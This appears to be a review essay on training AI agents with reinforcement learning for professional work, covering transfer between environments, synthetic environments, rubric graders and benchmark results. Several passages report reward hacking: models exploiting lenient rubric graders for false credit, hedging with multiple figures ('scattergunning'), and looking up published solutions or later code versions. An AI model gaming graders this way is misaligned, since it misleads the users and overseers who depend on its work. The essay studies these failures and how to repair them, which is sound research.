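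*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes that pretraining and fine-tuning supply the skills of each field, while RL teaches the behaviour that combines them. This general hypothesis fits these results. If it is right, a lab might need to pay for training in good working habits only once, though it would still need to check that the model has the skills of each profession.

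The programming result comes from one model and one training run. Before RL, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by Kimi K2.6, another lab's model. Ritchie and colleagues compare the finished model only with the one they started from, so some of the gain may have come from copying Kimi. They also didn't try an equal amount of programming practice, which might have helped more.

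### Two studies that disagree

Two other studies from early 2026 found less transfer, and their results conflict on whether training in one setting usually helps or harms performance in others.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, in one simulated setting at a time and tested it in the others. The settings were an online shop (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), laboratory work (SciWorld) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban). Scores in the settings it hadn't been trained on fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons they report. (This is a different Liu from the one behind *ProRL*.)

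Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did much the same with two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used WebShop and ALFWorld, and added a search-based quiz, a crafting game and a grid world called BabyAI. Scores in settings a model hadn't trained in rose in 28 of 40 comparisons. The average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with about 51 and 41 points in the setting each had trained in. Some scores fell sharply, such as the larger model's WebShop score, which dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI.

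Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results on those two benchmarks can be compared. Because the studies may score WebShop differently, the direction of each change matters more than its size.

| Training and test | Llama 8B | Llama 8B after warm-up | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
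| Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 15.3 → 21.9 |

The models' starting points explain some of the disagreement. Llama originally scored close to zero in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of RL there to reach 34.4% before the experiment began. ALFWorld training then cut that to 15.2%, so the model lost part of what it had recently learned, but it was still better at shopping than the original Llama. Xi and colleagues started from the models as released, which had no such recent gains to lose. The choice of environments can't explain the disagreement, at least for this pair, and neither can model size, since the Llama model and the larger Qwen model are nearly the same size.

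That doesn't explain the first row, where further training in WebShop seems to have damaged household skills that Llama already had. The warm-up column shows one remedy, which was to have the model imitate expert attempts at SciWorld and some of its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld before those runs. The model then lost much less in the two settings shown, but it lost more in Sokoban, which the warm-up left out.

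Xi and colleagues also found little forgetting when they trained a model fully in one setting and then in another. A model trained in WebShop scored 86.5 there, and still scored 86.3 after learning the crafting game. When they mixed all five settings in one run, the results were good in every setting. Commercial labs train on many kinds of task, so their models probably suffer less damage than a model trained in a single toy world.

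### What counts as a similar job?

Transfer was often strongest between tasks that need the same actions. The larger Qwen model gained 18.5 points in WebShop after training on the search quiz. Before training, it tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box, but afterwards it searched for the important details. Similarly, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training on one price-negotiation game raised a small model's score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, while training on scheduling meetings made it worse at haggling.

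Training on one job's tasks may help little with another job, even when the two look related. In *GDPevo* (2026), agents drew lessons from five tasks in one kind of business software (customer records, company operations or finance) and then applied them to another kind. With one learning method, the lessons lowered scores in five of six combinations, by up to five points. Five tasks are very few, but the result suggests that labs can't assume lessons will carry over between kinds of office software.

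Realism may matter less than Surge believes. Liu and colleagues found that training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle harmed performance in other settings less than training on realistic household chores did. The settings that did the least harm contained a lot of information and required long plans. When the team added irrelevant details to the training, such as the colour of a wall, the models did better overall in unfamiliar settings. The evidence is thin because the experiments covered only four settings, but it suggests that CoreCraft's untidy records may have helped the model more than its faithful imitation of a computer shop.

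Whether training carries over depends on the model as well as on how similar the jobs are. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL changes how often a model chooses each approach to a problem. In the simplest version of their theory, training keeps the approaches that the practice tasks favour, in their old proportions, and eliminates the rest. If the model carries out every suitable approach correctly, its success rate on a new job is:

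**success after training = (original share of approaches that training favours and the new job needs) ÷ (original share of all approaches that training favours)**

The table applies this to two imaginary models that receive the same training.

| Approach | Favoured by training? | Works in the new job? | Model 1 uses it | Model 2 uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 40% | 10% |
| B | Yes | Yes | 20% | 30% |
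| C | No | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| D | No | No | 10% | 50% |
| **Success before training** | | | **50%** | **40%** |
| **Success after training** | | | **33%** | **75%** |

Model 1 gets worse because the training eliminated approach C, which it relied on, while Model 2 gets better because the training eliminated approach D, its most common mistake. Real training doesn't eliminate approaches so completely, but the example shows how the same purchase can help one lab and harm another.

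It may also help explain the fall after BabyAI training. BabyAI lists the allowed actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the larger model came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation. The two models may have started with different habits. A lab therefore can't assume that Surge's gains with GLM 4.6 would appear in its own model, and would have to run the test itself.

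### Practice tasks for a few cents

CoreCraft left open whether cheaper tasks would have done as well. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that machine-made environments can also produce transfer.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an open model without commissioning any new human work. For general tool use, they took 10,000 tasks from 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000 of suitable difficulty. Each environment has a database, and a program checks whether the model has left the database in the right state, for example with a new playlist of an artist's most popular songs. This stage of training raised the model's score on τ²-Bench Retail from 74.0% to 83.8%, and on another tool-use test, MCP-Atlas, from 35.0% to 42.8%. Its scores in science, mathematics and programming stayed about the same or rose slightly.

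Amazon's gain of 9.8 points on the retail test is larger than the 7.4 points from Surge's expert-written tasks. But the comparison isn't fair to Surge, because the starting models differed and Amazon's had already been trained on nine million public examples, including a dataset named after τ²-Bench. The researchers screened for copied test questions and found none from that benchmark. Other models wrote many of the nine million examples, but people wrote some of the public material they were based on, so the training still relied on human expertise even though it used no new experts.

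Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, start with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order when demand varies and storage is limited. Ordinary software finds the best possible result. A language model then turns the problem into a business with its own story, records and tools, and the trainee has to run it without seeing the hidden figures. Its score is:

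**score = (trainee's result − default result) ÷ (best possible result − default result)**

If a simple default policy earns $100, the best possible plan earns $300 and the trainee earns $250, the trainee's score is (250 − 100) ÷ (300 − 100) = 0.75. The researchers made 3,300 such environments for one to three cents each, or at most about $100 in total. At the prices labs pay for expert tasks, the same number would cost at least $660,000.

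The trained 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.56 on new problems of the three kinds it was trained on. It improved by 0.63 on other optimisation problems, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems with a different structure or with limits on gathering information. On outside tests, it gained 2.8 points at using tools, and its travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulated year of running online shops, its average closing balance rose from about 54,000 to 183,000. The shop result comes from only five runs, on a test that several of the same researchers wrote.

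Shen and colleagues also tested whether the model could solve a problem separately from whether it could do the job. Before the additional training, the model scored 0.962 on five kinds of problem written out in full, but 0.231 when it had the same figures and had to act step by step in the simulated business. In one task it spent nearly all of its budget in the first three of seven periods. Training raised the step-by-step score to 0.875. For these problems at least, the model already knew how to find a solution from pretraining and earlier post-training, but it learned much of the skill of carrying one out from practice that no expert had written.

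### What is left for experts to supply?

Machines have a particular advantage over people in producing varied training environments. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models at Apple on different mixtures of synthetic tasks. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. In *ToolVerse* (2026), increasing the number of environments from 100 to 422 raised a model's score on τ²-Bench from 27.3% to 32.4%. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that building environments by hand severely limits their number and variety. A lab that wants only general tool use now has less reason to pay $2,000 for a calendar task.

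Experts seem harder to replace where no program can compute the best answer, as with a patient's discharge plan, than where one can, as with a delivery route. Some developers are trying to automate the experts' role here too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi generated thousands of environments for professional work, refined the rubrics in repeated rounds and used a language model as the grader. The process still began with a survey of tasks that professionals commonly do, and the grader was a version of the same model.

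Experts are also useful for tasks near the limit of what models can do. Chang and colleagues discarded every task that neither a strong existing model nor their own ever solved, because such a task might be broken. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes sound tasks that are too hard for both models. An expert can show that a hard task is possible by completing it, as the bankers behind *BankerToolBench* did with theirs.

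Computing costs also weaken the case for free tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, a $500 expert task would need to be only about 21% more useful than a free one to be worth buying. Nobody seems to have published a comparison in which two copies of one model train with the same total budget, one on expert tasks and the other on machine-made tasks.

### How much ground would transfer have to cover?

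Commercial models give only weak evidence of how far training transfers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs had deliberately targeted. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on these conditions. If so, the gains may not have carried over well even to programming under different conditions. But there was only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML, so the analysis could have missed a change.

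Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives an idea of how many jobs are far from the work that benchmarks cover. Mercor chose 29 public or in-house benchmarks in which a model has to do realistic work, and used a language model to match their prompts to the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one task with five or more matching prompts. Of the 18,797 tasks, 924 (about 5%) reach that threshold. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

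The map covers 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners, and it leaves out six of the 22 job families entirely. Lawyers have plenty of benchmark prompts, while legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any. Training on lawyers' work might carry over fairly easily to a court clerk's, since both handle filings and deadlines, but carrying it over to a physiotherapist's would be much harder.

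The true gap is probably smaller than it appears on the map. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family, left out those that leading models have already mastered, and acknowledges that any incomplete list understates coverage. It also sells data for filling such gaps. But five prompts is a very low bar for saying that a benchmark covers a task.

Public benchmarks also don't show which jobs labs have trained models on. Suppliers have advertised for chefs and police sergeants, so labs may well have trained models on jobs that have no public benchmark. A public benchmark for lawyers also doesn't prove that any lab has trained on lawyers' tasks. If a new model were good at a court clerk's work, outsiders couldn't tell whether the skill had carried over from other jobs or the lab had also bought clerks' tasks.

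## Can a rubric or a simulated workplace stand in for real professional standards?

Training on expert tasks teaches a model to do good work only if good work scores higher than bad work. A hospital can judge a discharge plan by a senior physician's opinion and by what happens to the patient. A training run usually relies only on a language model that scores the work against a list of criteria.

Two large public collections show how professionals write such lists. HealthBench, the OpenAI test behind the medical results described earlier, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians contributed to it. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose marks for harmful content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria to grade Google's AI answers. It reports that physicians wrote about 85% of them for one specific conversation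 each, and that the rest came from a small set that applies to many conversations.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) did something similar for law and finance. It recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks based on their own work or their clients' questions, and a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each task. Every criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information a grader needs, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. A second expert edited each rubric. Later an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on 93.9% of them. This review checked the criteria in the rubric, but gave the expert no way to flag missing ones.

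### What the expert leaves out

Rubrics with missing criteria can fail to penalize serious medical errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model plant a single clinical error in a copy of each. They then scored both versions with the same physician-written rubric. The most common result was a tie, and the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered copy. In one example, the two answers received indistinguishable scores even though a dose differed a hundredfold between them.

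Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. They were unanimous about some wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. Rubrics miss these errors because a physician can write that a good answer recommends a certain drug, but can't list every wrong dose that a model might attach to it.

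Adding criteria for known kinds of error partly helped. With a criterion about invented evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics, but it also flagged real studies that were too recent to be in its training data. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in an answer against web searches. This caught about 78% of the errors in a set of pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified that o3's original answers were error-free.

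Other standards are missing from rubrics because nobody can tell whether the work meets them when it is finished. A discharge plan can meet every criterion and the patient can still be back in hospital a week later. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same tests, though some have better design trade-offs. The difference may only become obvious months later, when somebody has to change the code.

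### Where experts disagree

Physicians graded the same HealthBench answers against the same criteria, usually with two physicians per answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was only 13.4% where medicine itself is uncertain, almost the same as for questions with no uncertainty. It rose to 28.0% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. Some of the disagreement is therefore avoidable, although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation between cases.

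Graders can also disagree because of the answer they are grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 grading decisions and found that the hard cases often involved broadly plausible answers that left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit. Graders then have to decide whether to give credit for something a physician would probably understand but a patient might not.

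Other professions may have no single standard to write down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that experts who judge business proposals apply different but reasonable standards. A rubric written by one of them will train a model to follow that expert's taste, and the score won't show that another expert would have preferred something else.

Automated graders agree with experts roughly as well as experts agree with each other. The usual measure is macro F1, which averages how well two graders match on "met" and on "not met", with 1 for perfect agreement. On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts scored 0.813 against each other, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.802 against the experts. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, roughly the level of agreement between physicians.

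An AI grader can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still be more lenient than another AI grader. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B matched physicians slightly better than they matched each other (0.698 versus 0.672). But it scored an open OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 had, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. The agreement figures cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, because those are the only ones the physicians graded. They leave out the criteria for individual conversations, which make up the large majority of the rubric and on which Gemma was more lenient.

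### Training against a rubric

An imperfect grader does more harm in training than in a test, because training rewards a model for whatever the grader wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they asked three leading models whether the Qwen model deserved credit for the criteria it had just begun to receive credit for.

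Only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on answers from before training were false credits. But during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The model's HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the stronger grader, the share of new credits that were false stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

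This adds to the earlier doubt about the medical gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, since they also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in training. Some of their improvement was probably real, though, because the model trained with a weak grader in the newer experiment also improved on HealthBench.

The false credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming only one of two required drugs. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing would help with the first group.

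The result with the strong grader is more troubling. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something and under 9% penalised faults, so adding more usually raised the score.

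Language models wrote these rubrics, and no physician confirmed the judges' preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that expert rubrics fail as badly. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, but by the same classification they still put 76% of their weight on what an answer contains and 22.5% on faults. Rubric writers have another reason to prefer criteria that ask for a mention, which are easier to grade than criteria that ask for judgement. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 21.5% of grades for criteria that ask for a mention and 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis.

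### Credit for content that isn't there

Physicians' rubrics also failed in *MetaRubric*, where Fan and Yoon (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations using the physicians' own criteria. As the training score rose, a panel of three stronger graders gave the model lower and lower scores.

In one conversation, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model said that guidelines differ between regions, but it asked no questions and gave no schedule. The grader still marked the criterion as met.

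To find out how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required and leave the general statements, then had two models grade the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content therefore did affect the grade, but much less than it should have. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have deleted too little, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the result.

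The four merger workbooks from the earlier example, which scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, illustrate how false credit affects training. Suppose the grader wrongly raises the weakest from 0.2 to 0.6, perhaps because it accepts a note about debt as a debt schedule. The mean rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and the standard deviation falls from about 0.22 to 0.17.

| Attempt | Correct score | Advantage | Score with false credit | Advantage |
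|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.15 | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.23 | 0.4 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.23 | 0.4 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +1.61 | 0.8 | +1.51 |

The worst workbook's advantage turns from clearly negative to slightly positive, so training now reinforces that workbook, including its missing schedule. The error also affects workbooks that the grader scored correctly. Attempts 2 and 3 are better than attempt 1, but training now pushes the model away from them about four times as hard as before.

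### Repairing the rubric and the grader

A stronger grader is the most obvious remedy, and in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues it gave about a seventh as many false credits. But it costs more to run and can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

Fan and Yoon have the grader give each criterion three marks, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest mark becomes the score. After each stage of training, another model rewrites vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", which is harder to satisfy with a remark about regions.

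With these and some other changes, Qwen3-8B scored 10.3% for accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 7.2% after ordinary GRPO. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 10.6% to 13.0%, but another variant of GRPO without the repairs reached 13.3%. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

They also retrained the smaller model from the beginning with the final, improved rubric, and it gained only 5% as much as it had when the rubric changed during training. This suggests that the best criteria depend on the mistakes a model is making at the time. If so, a lab would need experts, or a good substitute for them, throughout training instead of buying a finished rubric once.

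Other remedies deal with how criteria add up. In the banking benchmark, ten optional extras can make up for a balance sheet that doesn't balance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria so that none in a group earns credit unless all are met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit one fixed list.

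*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of criteria with a grader that looks at how two answers differ, writes criteria for those differences and compares the answers on each one. Experts can still edit the grader's general guideline on what matters in their field. This method could catch a wrong dose that no rubric writer foresaw, provided one answer has the right dose and the grader can identify it.

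Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the point where the three judges' scores peaked. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

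### How much error training tolerates

Not every grading mistake ruins a training run. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, which a program can grade almost perfectly, and added errors on purpose. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all the attempts at a problem, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. If *p* is the probability of a reversal:

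**average advantage = (1 − 2*p*) × correct advantage**

With *p* at 20%, the advantages are correct 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time, so 60% of the signal remains on average. The model's final score stayed within about one point of the error-free result up to this rate and within about two points at 30%, but fell sharply once the rate reached 40%. These figures are uncertain by more than one point.

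Real graders rarely reverse the results of a whole group at once. More often, a grader wrongly credits one workbook, which changes its rank within the group, as in the table above. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts 10% of the time, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 without errors. They ran only two such trials. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter language model as the grader, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model. All three researchers are affiliated with Handshake, which sells expert data and so benefits if imperfect grading is good enough.

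The experiment also generated new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly cancelled out over many attempts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that real errors depend on the question. If a grader always accepts a remark about regional guidelines as a request for the patient's location, further training only strengthens the model's habit of making that remark instead of asking. An average error rate therefore can't show whether a grader is safe to train with. A lab would also need to know which mistakes the grader repeats and whether a model can learn to cause them.

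### When the workplace is a copy

Simulated workplaces also have faults. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their main concern, although models' behavior had improved over the previous year. For example, a model might search for a published solution or look at later versions of a code repository that already contain the fix. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Another interviewee worried about how to stop contractors from using language models to write the tasks.

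These problems are expensive, but a careful supplier can fix many of them. Patel raises a harder one in his essay on learning on the job. He argues that a task must have a result somebody can check and must also be "grindable". A grindable task is one a model can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point, which matters because current training needs so many attempts.

Patel's first example is using a computer. A lab can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout, so the lab has to build a copy of the shop first. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code. He lists other possible reasons, such as less visual training data, and doesn't measure how much each contributes.

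Three pieces of professional work show how far the argument reaches.

| | Spreadsheet | Court case | Treatment with a result after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody check the result? | Yes, at once | Yes, when the court rules | Yes, after a year |
| Can a model try again from the same start? | Yes, thousands of times | No | No |
| What can a lab score immediately? | The finished workbook | The written arguments | The treatment plan |

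A lab can both repeat a spreadsheet task and check the results. It can give 64 copies of a model the same files, compare each workbook with a reference solution and start again a minute later. The rubric may still leave out something a client would care about, but the task itself is not an obstacle to training.

A court case has a clear result, but a lab can't bring back the same judge, witnesses and opponent to try a different opening argument. The verdict also depends on the facts, so a lab can't reliably judge a brief by whether it won. A lab can still train a model on tasks it can repeat, such as finding precedents and drafting briefs, using a lawyer's rubric for each. Those tasks may make up much of a lawyer's week, but they don't include deciding whether to settle.

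Treatment is even harder to judge, because a patient can't take two different drugs for the same year and then report on both. A standard trial needs about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of telling apart a drug that helps 75% of patients and one that helps 70%. And if each of the 450 updates in the medical run described above had to wait a year for new results, the run would take 450 years.

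Physicians don't learn most treatments from their own patients' results either. They rely on trials that other people have run, and a rubric based on those trials passes the evidence on to the model. Patel's argument is therefore weaker than it first appears for established treatments, but stronger where no such evidence exists, as with an unusual combination of illnesses or his own examples of building a business and winning an election.

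### Could models build the simulations?

Patel himself gives the main reply, that models may come to build the simulations. Once they can write accurate copies of complex applications, he expects rapid progress in computer use, and making the copies would also be good programming practice. The cheap synthetic environments described earlier are a step toward this. A copy is also fairly easy to verify, because a lab can give it and the original the same inputs and compare the results.

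Patel also describes a more speculative idea he calls "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its current job and practises there. The precedent is EfficientZero, which learned Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human who had played for the same time, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. He admits the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

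A lab could have models play the judge and the opposing lawyer in a court case, and repeat the hearing as often as it liked. But the model being trained would learn what persuades the simulated judge, which could make the same kind of mistakes as the graders that gave credit for missing content. The lab could test the simulated judge on real cases decided after the judge's training data ends. A judge that predicted those rulings well would be useful for practice, although a model trained against it for long enough might still find arguments that work only in the simulation.

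Simulated patients could be accurate where the biology is well understood, such as in how quickly the kidneys clear a drug. But if nobody knows a treatment's long-term effects, the simulation's designers would have to guess the result that the model is supposed to learn from. Checking that guess would require treating real patients and waiting a year to see the result.

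## How do models trained this way perform in real work?

Training with rubrics and simulated workplaces is useful only if the model does good work outside training. Scores have risen very quickly on tests that professionals write. Evidence from real workplaces takes longer to collect. In one Kenyan company's clinics, a model improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but it is uncertain whether patients recovered any better.

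### Scores on professionals' own tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compares models directly with professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

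*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. In November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks. Mercor ran the test itself, so its figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* also ranked Opus 5.5 first, but it rates models against one another, so it doesn't measure how they compare with people.

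Mercor's own test, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), puts the model in a simulated office. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on invented projects, producing 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. Professionals then wrote 480 tasks that a model can do only by using those files. One task is to find a company's price-earnings ratio when the share price is in one file and the earnings are in another. To pass a task, a model must meet every criterion in its rubric.

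In January 2026, the best pass rates were 27.3% in banking, 22.7% in consulting and 25.9% in law. The table shows how the best overall score has changed since then.

| Date in 2026 | Version of APEX-Agents | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | Original | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| July | Original | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% |
| September | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
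| November | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

Models have also outperformed some junior accountants on simplified tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting test. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts at four of these tasks, scored 100% every time and took at most ten minutes per attempt. But on the full versions of the accounting tasks, the best model in November scored only 71.5%.

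The best models score much lower on other tests. On a set of mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering projects, the best score Mercor lists is 48.3%. The best score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests financial analysts' research tasks, is 69.5%. On *GDPx*, which covers 11 fields including law, finance and chip design, the best model scores 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

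Some of the low scores come from strict marking. In a legal test from the software company Harvey, models must produce finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Artificial Analysis, in its version of the test, gives no credit for work that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. In its November results, GPT-6.2 Sol appears to have met 91.5% of the criteria but completed only 11.1% of the tasks. For comparison, if a task had 25 criteria and the model met each one independently 91.5% of the time, it would meet all 25 in only about 11% of attempts (0.915²⁵ ≈ 0.11). A law firm might find a draft that meets most of the criteria very useful, but a lawyer would still have to find the mistakes.

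### How much of the rise comes from bought data?

The leading labs don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how many of these points came from professionals' work, though they can identify some that didn't.

The best score on APEX-Agents rose by 60 points in ten months. About 25 of those points came between July and September, when both the best model and the test changed. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that Mercor cut the test to 80 tasks per profession and added missing information to the files so that each task had one correct answer. They say the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The other 35 points came while the test version stayed the same, so they are better evidence that the models improved.

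The revision also dealt with what Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". Many rubric criteria only checked whether an answer included the right figure, so a model could improve its chances by giving several, such as both a mean and a median where a banker would pick one. The new grading gives no credit for such hedging, and some older models' scores fell by over 20% under it, even though they had been warned in their instructions. Training on rubrics that reward any answer containing the right figure could plausibly teach this habit, but the test results can't show where the models learned it.

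Changing a model's tools or prompt can also improve its results without further training. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 480 original tasks. It passed 24.2% with a fixed list of office tools and 30.0% when it could write and run its own commands instead. Patwardhan and colleagues had earlier raised GPT-5's results on GDPval by five points with a prompt that told it to check its work and look at its finished pages. Before the prompt change, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

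Practice on the public tasks, or on close copies of them, is another possible reason for higher scores. As with leaderboards, such practice should show up as a lower score on new tasks of the same kind. Mercor wrote new tasks for GDPval, and an earlier ranking from Mercor gave these results:

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
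| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 scored lowest of the five models on the public tasks and highest on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, which would lower every model's score, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the change in ranking. Some of the other models had probably trained on material close to the public tasks. In November, Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on the new tasks, and the gap between its scores on the two sets was 12.5 points. Mercor's new set has only 132 tasks, so each score could be off by several points.

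At least one developer openly uses benchmark results to guide training. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes how the company Apodex sorts its model's benchmark errors and failures in use by the capability that was missing, then creates training tasks for those capabilities. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, and the skills may well be useful at work. However, a later score on the same benchmark partly measures how well the developer responded to the earlier one.

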